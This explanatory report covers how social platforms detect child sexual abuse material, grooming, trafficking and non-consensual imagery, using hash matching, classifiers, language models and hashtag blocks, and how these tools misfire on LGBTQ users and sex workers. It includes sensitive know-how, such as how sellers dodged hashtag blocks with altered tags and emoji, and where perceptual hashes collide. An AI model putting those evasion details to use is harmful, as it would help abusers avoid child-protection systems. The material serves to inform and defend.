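# Automated moderation of sexual and exploitative content on social platforms, and its effects on marginalised users

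## What are platforms trying to stop, and how do they decide?

Content moderation means finding posts, messages and accounts that break the law or a platform's rules, and deciding what to do about them. On large social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, software sorts content first because users upload far more than any staff could review. Human moderators mainly see what the software or other users flag. Child sexual abuse, trafficking and other sexual exploitation are among the most serious harms that automated systems look for. These systems also remove or hide lawful posts, and LGBTQ people, sex workers and sex educators report this most often.

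### The kinds of exploitation

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child. Many statutes still call it "child pornography", a term that Greijer and Doek (2025), in *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, advise against using outside legal texts. They reserve CSAM for material that depicts abuse or focuses on a child's genitals, and put other sexualised pictures of children in a wider class, though they acknowledge that agencies often use the terms for the two classes interchangeably. The boundary is also unclear in practice. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house to which platforms report child sexual exploitation, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* has a separate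 "exploitative" category for pictures of identified victims that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Three of the 48 states that have ratified the Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on child sexual abuse, have opted out of criminalising realistic artificial images of children who do not exist.

Grooming means building a relationship with a child, online or in person, to bring about sexual contact. Greijer and Doek see no reason for the definition to require a meeting in person, since the abuse can happen entirely online. Citing a 2013 British threat assessment, they add that offenders often don't take the time to build trust and instead immediately try to get something they can use to coerce the child.

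Sexual extortion is blackmail that uses sexual images of the victim. The blackmailer may want more images, sexual acts or money, and the victim may be an adult or a child. In the financial form that NCMEC describes, an offender with a fake account persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture, then immediately demands payment. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who took their own lives after being extorted this way.

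Sex trafficking is commercial sex obtained by force, fraud or coercion, or involving anyone under 18. The US statute, reproduced in the federal Administration for Children and Families' *Human Trafficking*, requires no proof of force where the person is a minor and counts anything of value as payment. Sex work is commercial sexual services or performance by consenting adults, and it is legal in some places and criminal in others.

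Forced domestic labour, or domestic servitude, is work in a private home under force, fraud or coercion. Platforms police it under the same trafficking rules even when it doesn't involve sex. In a letter about such cases, Meta (2023), which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote that its moderators look for signs that someone intends to recruit a person into exploitative conditions, or to sell or transfer a person. Two years later, Meta (2025) removed multiple posts from a Facebook group after the news site Raseef22 had written about the group.

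The last category is intimate images shared without consent. The image itself may be lawful, and whether publishing it is wrong depends on who published it. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required covered platforms since 19 May 2026 to remove such an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces it.

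Nearly all the content that platforms try to stop closely resembles some lawful content. A parent's beach photograph shows a child with few clothes on. An escort's advertisement may use the same words whether or not someone is forcing the escort to work, and a nude that its subject posted proudly can be identical to one that a former partner posted in revenge. Breastfeeding pictures, life drawing and sex education contain the body parts and vocabulary that detection systems learn to associate with pornography. Keyword filters can also catch queer people's descriptions of themselves. Griffin (2024), in *The Heteronormative Male Gaze*, points out that these filters most affect minorities who have reclaimed slurs for their own use. Whether a post is harmful usually depends on age, consent, coercion or intent, and a single post often shows none of these.

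The family photograph is the hardest example because the same file can be innocent in one place and part of a crime in another. Greijer and Doek discuss an ordinary picture of a young child in a bikini that strangers circulate on a forum for people with a sexual interest in children. They would treat that use as an offence whether or not the image is pornographic.

### Law, rule and software

Moderation involves three overlapping categories: content the law forbids, content the platform's rules forbid, and content its software flags. A post can belong to some of these categories and not others.

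Platform rules often forbid much that the law allows. Meta's *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language* bans offering or asking for paid sex, sex chats or "erotic dancing or stripping", even in countries where all of this is legal between adults. Meta says this is because such deals may involve trafficking or coercion. Meta's *Human exploitation* bans trafficking, but also any content in which a third party recruits for, facilitates or benefits from commercial sex, even if no one was coerced. Meta's advertising standard, *Human Exploitation*, also bans recruiting domestic helpers for private homes, a ban that, as worded, covers honest agencies too. Under *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, Meta removes sexual imagery by default to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content, with exceptions that include breastfeeding, protest, medical images and real-world art.

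The rules on child nudity leave far less room for exceptions. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company removes it regardless of the context or the sharer's motive. A parent's bath-time photo of their child can therefore break the rule even if it is lawful.

Platforms can also allow content that local law prohibits. Griffin describes X, formerly Twitter, as the only major platform that does not generally ban sexual content. German media regulators regularly report pornography on X for removal because German youth protection law prohibits adult content where minors can access it.

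Moderation software only approximates the platform's written rules. It can flag a post that both the law and the rules allow, or miss a message from a groomer who writes nothing that sounds sexual.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a small venue advertises a queer cabaret with a photograph of a performer in a corset and a long skirt, leaning towards the camera. The caption gives the date and a ticket link.

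When someone uploads a post, the platform may first compute a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when an image is resized, and compare it with the codes of known abuse images. If the cabaret post matches none of them, trained models called classifiers then score how likely it is to belong to each category of prohibited content. Say the nudity classifier returns 0.15 and the solicitation classifier 0.72. The platform has set score thresholds for action, perhaps removing posts automatically above 0.95 and sending anything else above 0.60 to review. The cabaret post goes to review because of its solicitation score.

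The reviewer, a person or another model, now has to apply Meta's rules, which could support either keeping or removing this post. The nudity standard permits images of "sexual or erotic dancing" for adult viewers, but the solicitation standard bans offering erotic dancing. One version of the solicitation standard, Meta's *Sexual solicitation*, also covers "implicit" solicitation, meaning contact details together with a suggestive element such as a pose or an emoji. Whether the poster stays up depends on whether the reviewer sees a picture of a performance or an offer of one, and whether the ticket link counts as contact details.

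The platform can then do several things, singly or together:

- leave the post alone, or put a warning screen over it;
- restrict it to users aged 18 and over;
- demote it, that is, show or recommend it less often without removing it (users call this shadowbanning);
- remove it;
- suspend or ban the account, for which Meta may also rely on behaviour, such as a user's interactions with other accounts that broke the trafficking rules;
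- report the user to the authorities.

Only the last of these reaches outside the platform. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it, so a cabaret poster should never be reported. Meta makes these reports for users worldwide, and its *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) describes how NCMEC passes reports about Indian users to India's national cybercrime portal.

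After a removal, the venue should receive a notice. Meta's *Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity* page describes the usual steps, in which the company tells the user which rule applied, explains it, and offers another review. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires both an explanation and a way to appeal. Platforms often demote posts without telling the user, which may be worse for a venue than removal. Most of the 12 queer Berliners whom Griffin interviewed used Instagram to find local events, especially club nights and drag shows, and people who never see a poster won't know to appeal against its demotion.

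The cabaret example is invented, but the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes a real case. The Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. A US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary published two posts with bare-chested photographs, their nipples covered, and captions about one partner's upcoming chest surgery and a fundraiser to pay for it. An automated system rated the first post unlikely to break the rules and closed the report without review. Three users then reported it, and human moderators cleared it. After a fourth user reported it, another moderator removed it as sexual solicitation. Automated systems sent the second post to human review three times. Moderators cleared it twice and removed it the third time. Meta rejected the couple's appeals over both removals and restored the posts only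 after the Board took up the cases. By then, Meta could not tell the Board all the rules its automated systems had been enforcing when they flagged the photographs.

People made both final decisions, but automation kept sending the second post back for review. Software closed three of the reports on the two posts without showing them to a moderator. Each flag or report that did reach a moderator was another chance for the post to be removed, since one decision against it was enough.

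### Counting mistakes

Researchers and platforms use a few standard terms for such errors. For example, in a set of 100 posts, 10 might break a given rule while a system flags 12.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The four posts flagged wrongly are false positives, and the two rule-breaking posts the system missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

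Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. With a higher threshold, the system might flag only five posts, all correctly. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would drop to 50% and five bad posts would stay up. With a lower threshold, it might flag 25 posts and catch all ten bad ones, but the other 15 would be innocent and precision would be 40%. A better model can improve both figures at once, but for any given model, someone has to choose which mistake to make more often. The sensible choice may be different for CSAM than for cabaret posters.

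The table measures errors against the platform's rule, not against the law or anyone's idea of harm. So if the rule bans advertising a legal striptease show, removing the advertisement counts as a success and raises the precision.

### A misapplied rule and an over-broad one

People who say that a platform "censored" them may be making either of two complaints. One is that the platform misapplied its own rule. In the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, automated systems had removed an Instagram post even though the nudity rule had an exception for breast cancer awareness. This is over-removal in the strict sense, because both the law and the platform's rule allowed the post. The other complaint is that the platform applied its rule correctly but the rule is too broad, for example when it prohibits a dancer's advertisement for a legal show.

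Under Meta's public rule, implicit solicitation meant an offer or request for something sexual, combined with a suggestive element. Meta's internal guidance for moderators was much wider. It counted links to social media profiles and subscription sites as an offer, and breasts covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose. The Oversight Board concluded that the couple's fundraising link would technically qualify under that guidance, although their posts asked for nothing sexual. Meta called the removals "enforcement errors", but also admitted that moderators could make mistakes by applying the guidance too literally. Its example was a picture of a model in a suggestive pose who tags the photographer to give credit, which a moderator would remove by following the guidance literally.

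Meta's case for broad rules is worth considering, because software and hurried moderators cannot tell whether the people in an image consented to its being shared. In its reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, Meta argued that allowing all nudity would let through more intimate images shared without consent, and that women and gender non-conforming people would probably suffer most. It promised to bring its internal guidance into line with the public rule but would not publish a full list of examples, saying people could use it to evade the rule. The Board accepted that preventing trafficking and protecting minors are legitimate aims, but found that these two removals had done nothing for safety.

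Appeals can correct a misapplied rule but do very little about a broad one. Griffin argues that under the Digital Services Act, users can contest a decision but not the policy behind it. One interviewee, Marina, wanted Instagram to reassess its rules "from the ground up" instead of working through complaints. The interviews can't show how often rules are misapplied or too broad, because they covered only twelve people, recruited through acquaintances. Only four of them had lost posts, one under a rule on violence and dangerous organisations. The legal point doesn't depend on the sample, because if a rule bans a lawful show, an appeal that applies the rule correctly will uphold the ban.

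## How do platforms detect exploitative images, messages and advertisements?

Platforms detect exploitation in two broad ways. Hash matching finds new copies of images that people have already judged abusive. The other techniques, from nudity classifiers to language models, estimate how a person would judge material that nobody has reviewed. Companies usually combine several techniques. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo all described a layered approach to the EU, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

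### Exact copies

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. MD5, an older cryptographic hash function, works on the file's raw data, so changing a single pixel produces a very different code. If an upload has the same MD5 code as a known abuse image, the two files are almost certainly identical. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, treats the error rate of such comparisons as negligible.

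However, MD5 misses a great deal because apps routinely convert or compress pictures as people share them, and each converted copy gets a new MD5 code even though it looks the same. Whenever software fails to recognise a known picture, someone has to look at it again. Drawing on their work with the Australian Federal Police, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) conservatively estimate in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that there are hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

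Exact matching is still worth running because it is fast and its results are hard to dispute. Microsoft uses MD5 alongside its own perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, on its consumer services. NCMEC uses both, plus another cryptographic hash, SHA-1, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024).

### From a picture to 256 bits

A perceptual hash survives compression because it depends on what the picture looks like. Meta released its version, PDQ, as open-source software in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that they wanted to help smaller companies and non-profits find abusive content and share hashes more easily.

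The documentation for one implementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), sets out the steps:

1. Shrink the image so that neither side is longer than 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to greyscale.
3. Blur it and shrink it again, to a grid of 64 by 64 points.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, and keep the 256 numbers that measure the broadest patterns.
5. Find the median of those 256 numbers. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

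The result is a string of 256 bits that roughly records where the picture is light and dark, without its colour, fine detail or file format.

The software compares two images by counting the bits that differ between their codes, a figure known as the Hamming distance. Meta recommends treating two images as a match if this distance is 31 or less.

A simplified example with eight numbers instead of 256 shows how this works. Suppose an abuse image is on a list and two users each upload a picture. One is a compressed copy of the listed image, and the other is unrelated.

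| Image | The eight numbers | Median | Code | Bits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 41, −12, 7, −30, 18, 3, −5, 22 | 5 | 10101001 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 40, −11, 4, −29, 17, 6, −5, 21 | 5 | 10001101 | 2 |
| Unrelated photo | −8, 25, −19, 14, 31, −2, −27, 9 | 3.5 | 01011001 | 4 |

Compression changed seven of the eight numbers slightly, but only two of them crossed the median. With a threshold of 2, the software would flag the copy and ignore the unrelated photo.

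Codes this short would be useless in practice. Splitting eight different numbers at the median always gives four 1s and four 0s, so only 70 codes are possible, and 17 of them lie within 2 bits of the listed image's code. If all codes were equally common, about a quarter of unrelated photos would match by chance.

With 256 bits, chance matches become very rare. Two unrelated images should differ in about 128 bits, as if each bit were set by a coin toss. If the tosses were independent, the standard deviation would be 8 bits, and a distance of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real photographs are less random than coin tosses because many share a layout, such as a head and shoulders against a plain wall. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) tested several hash functions on a million photographs from Flickr,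 comparing each with 50 others chosen at random. PDQ's distances clustered closely around half the bits, probably by design, to keep false positives down.

Ordinary copies of an image usually have codes close to the original's. In an example from *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026), compressing a picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 bits of its code and shrinking it changed 10, while a different picture's code was 120 bits away. Dalins and colleagues tested 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material. After they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% had codes within 30 bits of the original, and almost 95% kept exactly the same code.

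A platform can choose its own threshold. If it allows more than 31 differing bits, it will find more altered copies but also flag more unrelated pictures. Images with hardly any features, such as a photograph of a blank wall, produce unreliable codes, which are a problem at any threshold. PDQ therefore gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, and Meta recommends discarding codes that score below 50.

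### PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA does the same job using a different calculation. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed it in 2009, and it remains the most widely used tool for finding known CSAM. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, so outside accounts are reconstructions. According to Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, the software appears to convert the image to greyscale, shrink it to 26 by 26 pixels and divide it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block it calculates four numbers that record how sharply the brightness rises and falls across and down the block, giving 144 numbers in total, each between 0 and 255.

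Each PhotoDNA code is a list of 144 numbers. The usual way to compare two codes is to subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A small result means the images are similar. Steinebach knows of no official threshold for how small it has to be, so whoever runs the software chooses one.

The secrecy makes it harder to manipulate the system deliberately. But Ofcom points out that public scrutiny could help reduce accidental errors. The European Commission cites an estimate of at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced that figure to a 2019 document by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. In their own tests, they found unaltered photographs of different people's faces whose PhotoDNA codes were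 close enough to count as matches at some thresholds.

Such accidents happen because these hashes are used to compare whole pictures, not to identify what is in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. Microsoft likewise stresses that PhotoDNA is not facial recognition and cannot identify a person. A new photograph of a child will therefore normally go unmatched, even if earlier images of that child's abuse are on every list.

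Platforms also use hash matching for video. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes PhotoDNA for Video, which hashes selected frames, and CSAI Match, which YouTube developed and Adobe, Tumblr and Reddit have used. Meta's video hash, TMK+PDQF, also records how the frames change over time.

### What goes on the list

Hash matching relies on people having judged the original file correctly. Analysts at NCMEC check every file at least three times before adding its hash to the list for technology companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Using the list is voluntary, and far fewer companies received it than the roughly 300 that sent CyberTipline reports that year, though some of the others may use different lists, such as that of Britain's Internet Watch Foundation.

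Hash lists are effective because offenders pass the same files around for years. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times. NCMEC's analysts label each file with details such as the child's estimated age range. When the same file comes in again, software recognises it, so staff can focus on images they haven't seen, where a child may still be in danger.

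If an analyst adds the wrong image to a shared hash list, every company that uses the list will flag it. Outsiders can hardly check for such mistakes, because possessing the underlying images is usually a crime. Ofcom notes that it may be impossible to find out why someone added a particular hash. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn, however, told the Commission that they have analysts review items associated with hash databases or check the quality of existing hashes.

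Hash lists can also show whether the person in an image agreed to its being shared, which software cannot work out from the image itself. The StopNCII database holds hashes of intimate images that victims have submitted themselves. NCMEC's Take It Down service does the same for people who were under 18 when the pictures were taken, and in 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering 273,000 images and videos. Participating platforms can then use the hashes to look for copies.

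### Images that nobody has reviewed

Hash matching cannot find an image that isn't on a list, so platforms also use classifiers. To build a classifier, engineers collect a large set of images and people label each one, for instance as "nudity" or "no nudity". Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels as often as possible.

A new image's score measures how closely it resembles the labelled examples. A nudity score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the image shows nudity only if engineers have checked the scores against real uploads and corrected them. A model's scores can be too close to 0 or 1, and the model may make more errors on kinds of pictures that were rare in its training set.

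CSAM detectors are also hard to build because the law severely restricts who may hold the images needed to train them. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes the workaround of training separate models on lawful material, starting with one for sexual activity and one for age, and then combining them. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) lists this combination among earlier methods, but its own method scores file and folder names instead of analysing the images.

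Suppose one model scores an image 0.95 for sexual activity, and the other estimates a 0.40 chance that the person is under 18. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives 0.38. A platform that sends every image that scores above 0.30 to a reviewer would send this one.

Age estimation is the weak part of this calculation because a model can estimate age only from appearance, which does not reliably show whether someone has reached the legal age of 18. An image of a young-looking adult performer can therefore have a combined score above the threshold, while an image of a 16-year-old who looks older can score below it. The method can also go wrong when the nudity and the apparent age belong to different people, for example if an adult's nude selfie has a framed photograph of a child in the background.

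Newer tools rely less on this kind of assembly. The child-protection organisation Thorn sells a classifier that it said in 2021 could reach 99% precision. Discord built a detector on CLIP, an open model from OpenAI. CLIP has already learned many visual concepts from images paired with text, so engineers can adapt it to a new task with far fewer labelled examples. The Commission reports that Discord's tool found both known and previously unknown CSAM, and that Discord has made it available to other companies for free.

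Google told the Commission that in 2023 its staff reviewed all media its systems had flagged as possible new CSAM before reporting it to the authorities.

### What the pixels leave out

Adult nudity classifiers are easier to train because lawful examples are plentiful. However, much of what matters under the rules isn't visible in the image. An annotator can label a visible nipple fairly reliably, but usually can't tell from the image alone whether the person in it agreed to its publication, or whether the photograph is there to show other patients what a mastectomy scar looks like.

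When someone willingly publishes a nude of themselves and a former partner later reposts it, a classifier that receives only the image must give both posts the same score. If the rules allow one post and forbid the other, a platform that acts on that score alone will get one of them wrong, however well the classifier is trained.

The exceptions in Meta's nudity rule cause similar difficulties because they depend on purpose. A bare breast may be part of a protest, a medical lesson or an advertisement for paid sex. Sometimes the setting, such as a hospital bed or a protest banner, indicates the purpose, and a model can learn to use such clues. Often the only clue is in the caption or elsewhere on the account, neither of which an image classifier receives.

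### Conversations

Grooming is hard to detect from a single message. "Are you home by yourself?" could come from a child's mother or from a stranger. Detection tools therefore score whole conversations. According to the European Commission, the software rates a suspicious conversation on several characteristics and combines the ratings into an overall probability of grooming. Human reviewers then assess conversations that score above a threshold.

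In an invented example, a 30-year-old messages a 13-year-old without using any sexual words. The risk score might be 0.05 after a greeting and a question about school. It might rise to 0.35 when the adult asks whether the child's parents check the phone, and to 0.85 when the adult asks for a photograph and promises to keep it secret.

Some tools also use information from outside the text. Meta's classifier, for instance, combines language analysis with metadata. Microsoft developed a tool called Project Artemis with Thorn and several companies popular with young people, including Roblox and Kik. Yubo has its own tool, and reports that its moderators confirmed 87% of the conversations it flagged. Yubo calls this figure accuracy, but it is precision, and it doesn't show how many groomers the tool missed.

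A tool trained on conversations in which offenders slowly build trust may miss an offender who demands a picture almost immediately, which Greijer and Doek describe as common. It may also flag conversations that aren't exploitative, since two teenagers flirting can produce many of the same signals. So could a helpline volunteer answering a gay 15-year-old's questions about sex, because that conversation involves an adult, a minor, sexual language and probably something the parents don't know.

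These tools have to process the words in a message to find patterns, and a person may read a conversation that the software flags. The Commission's statement that the tools find patterns "without being able to deduce the substance of the content" is therefore hard to accept as a description of what happens to users' messages. The software also needs access to the text, so providers cannot run it on their own servers if the service uses end-to-end encryption.

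### Advertisements and the problem of labels

Trafficking is even harder to detect, because researchers seldom know which advertisements involve it. Ideally, they would train a model on advertisements that investigators had traced to proven cases and others that they had cleared. Few such collections exist, since most advertisements never lead to an investigation, and an escort's advertisement reads much the same whether or not the escort is being trafficked.

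In *Combating Human Trafficking with Multimodal Deep Models*, Tong, Zadeh and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to predict how strongly experts would suspect trafficking in an escort advertisement, using its text and images together. They used Trafficking-10k, a dataset of more than 10,000 advertisements that experts had rated for suspected trafficking on a seven-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly".

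Training the model on experts' ratings was a sensible way to start, and the model could save a lot of time by sorting thousands of advertisements as an experienced investigator would. But it learned to predict which advertisements the experts would find suspicious, which could differ from those that involved trafficking. If the experts wrongly believed that, say, a mention of travel or a particular nationality was a sign of coercion, the model would have learned this too. Testing wouldn't reveal the error, because the same experts had rated the test advertisements.

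Later researchers tried to depend less on such ratings. *InfoShield* (Lee, Vajiac and colleagues, 2021) looked for small clusters of nearly identical advertisements, on the theory that a trafficker writes advertisements for several victims while an independent worker writes only her own. *IDTraffickers* (Saxena and colleagues, 2023) used phone numbers to group 87,595 advertisements by vendor, then trained models to recognise a vendor's writing style.

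Anyone can check whether advertisements share phone numbers or copied sentences. These matches show that the advertisements have a common author, which gives an investigator a lead, but they don't show force, fraud or coercion. Two friends who work from the same flat and share a phone for safety would produce the same pattern, as would a legal escort agency.

Meta's trafficking rule also covers third parties who profit from commercial sex, even when no one is coerced. A cluster of advertisements that share one phone number is therefore fairly good evidence that someone broke the rule, but much weaker evidence of trafficking. A platform that counts every such removal as "trafficking content" will overstate how much trafficking it has found.

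### Models that apply a written policy

Conventional classifiers learn a rule from thousands of labelled examples. A platform can instead send a large language model the text of its policy, along with the post's caption, the image if the model accepts images, and perhaps some comments or the user's profile. The model returns a verdict, often with the clause that applies and a short explanation. If the platform needs a score, it can use the probability that the model assigns to "breaks the rule" rather than "allowed". When the policy changes, staff can rewrite the instructions instead of labelling new examples.

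This fixes part of the context problem. If a caption reads "two weeks after my mastectomy" and the policy has an exception for medical images, the model can apply that exception. It can also take account of slang, or of a queer user's joking use of a word that a keyword filter would block. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes newer systems that handle more of this context and work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. The older systems covered around 80 languages. Meta says people will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

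A language model can only apply the policy it is given. If it followed Meta's internal guidance on solicitation literally, it could remove every suggestive picture that credits a photographer, in every language it covers. Human moderators apply the guidance inconsistently, so they let some of these pictures through.

Models also make mistakes unrelated to the policy. A small change in the wording of the instructions can change the verdict in a borderline case. The explanation given with a verdict may sound convincing without reflecting what produced the verdict, so a reviewer should check the explanation against the post. If neither the post nor the profile indicates a person's age or consent, the model's verdict is a guess, as an image classifier's would be.

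### Account networks

Platforms can find some of the missing evidence in how accounts behave. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yubo told the European Commission that they process data such as usernames and IP addresses as well as content. Software can use such records to build a map in which each account is a point and each contact, shared device or shared IP address is a line, then score an account partly on its connections. An adult who has sent greetings to 60 children in a week stands out on this map, even if each greeting is harmless on its own.

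These signals can expose offenders whose posts reveal nothing, and they can show that several accounts belong to one operation. But platforms that use them can also penalise people for who their contacts are. Suppose a platform has removed 30 of an account's 200 contacts for sexual solicitation. That is a useful warning if the account's owner recruits for a trafficking ring, but it would be unremarkable for a sex worker, a drag performer or a nurse who runs a sexual health clinic. If the platform removed some of those 30 contacts by mistake, those mistakes also count against the owner.

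## What do hashtag restrictions achieve, and whom do they hide?

A map of accounts shows only the contacts that people have already made. Many of those contacts begin with a hashtag, a word or phrase marked with a # sign in a post. Searching for a hashtag brings up posts from strangers who also used it. Nobody owns a hashtag, and people don't need approval to use one.

Hashtags help people find each other when they can't easily ask around. A gay 15-year-old who knows no other gay people at school can search for one word and find thousands. Someone who wants to buy sexual images of children also needs a public word that sellers will recognise. When a platform blocks a hashtag, everyone who used it loses that way of finding others.

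### Forms of restriction

Platforms can restrict a hashtag lightly or heavily, and they sometimes combine these measures.

| Restriction | What someone searching for the tag sees | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | No results, or links to sources of help | Viewing the posts on their authors' profiles |
| Hidden posts | A notice, with few posts or none | Viewing the posts on their authors' profiles |
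| Warning screen | A message about the content and a button to continue | Everything, after one more tap |
| Removal from suggestions | Normal results, but only after typing the whole tag | Search |
| Filter for teenagers | A blank page for users under 18 | Everything, for adults who leave the filter off |

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of eating-disorder content on TikTok, includes a screenshot of a full block that sends the searcher to mental health resources. Instagram hid posts on its page for #stripper. When Vice looked, the page had no top posts, and a notice said users had reported "some content that may not meet Instagram's community guidelines". That wording suggests a few complaints could be enough to hide everyone else's posts too.

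These measures all leave the post up. Followers can still see it, so its author may not notice that strangers can't. For The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied*, reporters posted test photographs on Instagram in early 2024 and found that the platform never notified their accounts when it left a post off a hashtag page.

### Two markets that used hashtags

The strongest case for restricting hashtags comes from an Instagram investigation published in June 2023. The Wall Street Journal gave the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of social media, a list of tags that seemed to advertise "self-generated" CSAM, meaning sexual images that minors make of themselves. *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (Thiel, 2023) reported large networks of accounts that appeared to belong to minors and openly offered such images for sale. Instagram was the main platform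 for these networks.

*Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network*, the Journal's article (Horwitz and Blunt, 2023), reports that the Stanford team started from the hashtags and found 405 seller accounts on Instagram and 128 on Twitter, now X. Together, 112 of the Instagram sellers had 22,000 different followers. In *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, a Stanford Law School podcast episode, David Thiel said that most sellers appeared to be children aged 12 to 17, but that some might be impersonators or scammers.

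These sellers kept explicit pictures off Instagram and delivered them through other services, so hash matching on Instagram could not detect them. The hashtags were among the few visible signs of the trade. When people searched for some of these hashtags, Instagram warned them that the results might contain images of child sexual abuse, but offered a button to see the results anyway.

According to Thiel, Instagram built that screen for subjects such as eating disorders. It makes sense there, because a person in recovery may want to read on after a warning, but not for images that are a crime to possess. Instagram removed the button after the Journal asked about it, but declined to say why it had offered it.

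Meta also told the Journal that it had blocked thousands of hashtags that sexualised children, some with millions of posts. Meta's *Our Work To Fight Online Predators* (December 2023) described a single list of terms for Facebook and Instagram. Meta may block hashtags that contain a listed term, stop the term from producing search results, and send accounts to reviewers. The company gets terms from child-safety organisations and its own investigators. It also uses machine learning to find words that people search for in the same session as a prohibited term, or put in the same caption as a prohibited hashtag.

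This last method could easily pick up innocent words. Suppose 300 posts combine a prohibited tag with a popular one that appears on two million posts, while 80 posts combine it with an obscure tag that appears on only 100. A raw count would make the popular tag look more suspicious, even though only 0.015% of its posts also carry the prohibited tag, compared with 80% for the obscure one. Meta does not specify in its description which measure it uses, or whether a person checks each new term before software acts on it.

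The other market was in domestic workers. In the 2019 BBC News investigation *Slave markets found on Instagram and other apps*, reporters posed as a couple newly arrived in Kuwait. They spoke to 57 people using apps to sell their domestic workers and visited more than a dozen sellers. Most of the sellers advised taking away the worker's passport and confining her to the house. One offered them a 16-year-old girl from Guinea.

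The reporters found those sellers through 4Sale, a general marketplace app, but some of the trade took place on Instagram, where sellers advertised with hashtags that Instagram's algorithms helped to promote, then negotiated in private messages. Facebook, Instagram's owner, banned one Arabic hashtag in response and, according to BBC News' *Maids for sale*, removed 703 Instagram accounts. Related listings were still active when the BBC published its findings.

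4Sale closed its whole section for domestic workers. Instagram had no such section, and a seller who loses a hashtag there can use another. Losing an account is a bigger setback because the seller also loses its followers. However, the sellers of child-abuse material whom Horwitz and Blunt describe prepared for this by listing backup accounts in their profiles.

### After Instagram blocked the tags

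Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* describes a smaller follow-up test. Both platforms had restricted many of the old hashtags, and Instagram had turned its warning screen into a full block. The researchers still found 162 likely sellers and 70 likely buyers on Instagram. The original investigation had found 405 sellers, but it took months, while the team gathered most of the new data within a week, so the two figures can't show whether the trade had shrunk.

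They found that slightly altered versions of blocked hashtags still worked. Thiel had seen the same thing in the first investigation, when altered tags stayed up for weeks. The Observatory recommended blocking any hashtag that contains a string of letters closely tied to the trade, instead of only exact matches. This is sensible for a word that nobody else uses, but with common words it would block many harmless tags. A ban on every tag containing "sex", for example, would catch #bisexual, #intersex, #sexeducation and #Essex.

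Some sellers used a single emoji as a hashtag. The researchers acknowledged that such a tag is harder to ban because an emoji can mean many things, and that banning all emoji from hashtags would probably go too far. They suggested that platforms review the emoji that become popular in these networks.

Blocking a search term also does little to change what a platform recommends. When researchers used test accounts to view a single account in the network, Instagram immediately suggested others. The Stanford report, in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, lists hashtags among the reasons buyers and sellers found each other on Instagram, but emphasises "the effective recommendation algorithm" most.

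Instagram's features sometimes undermined its blocks. After it stopped showing results for the name of a file-transfer service notorious for abuse material, its search box still suggested variations of the name. In another case, Sarah Adams, a Canadian mother who campaigns on child safety, viewed an abusive account for a few seconds to report it. Over the next few days, parents who visited her profile told her that Instagram was recommending the abusive account to them.

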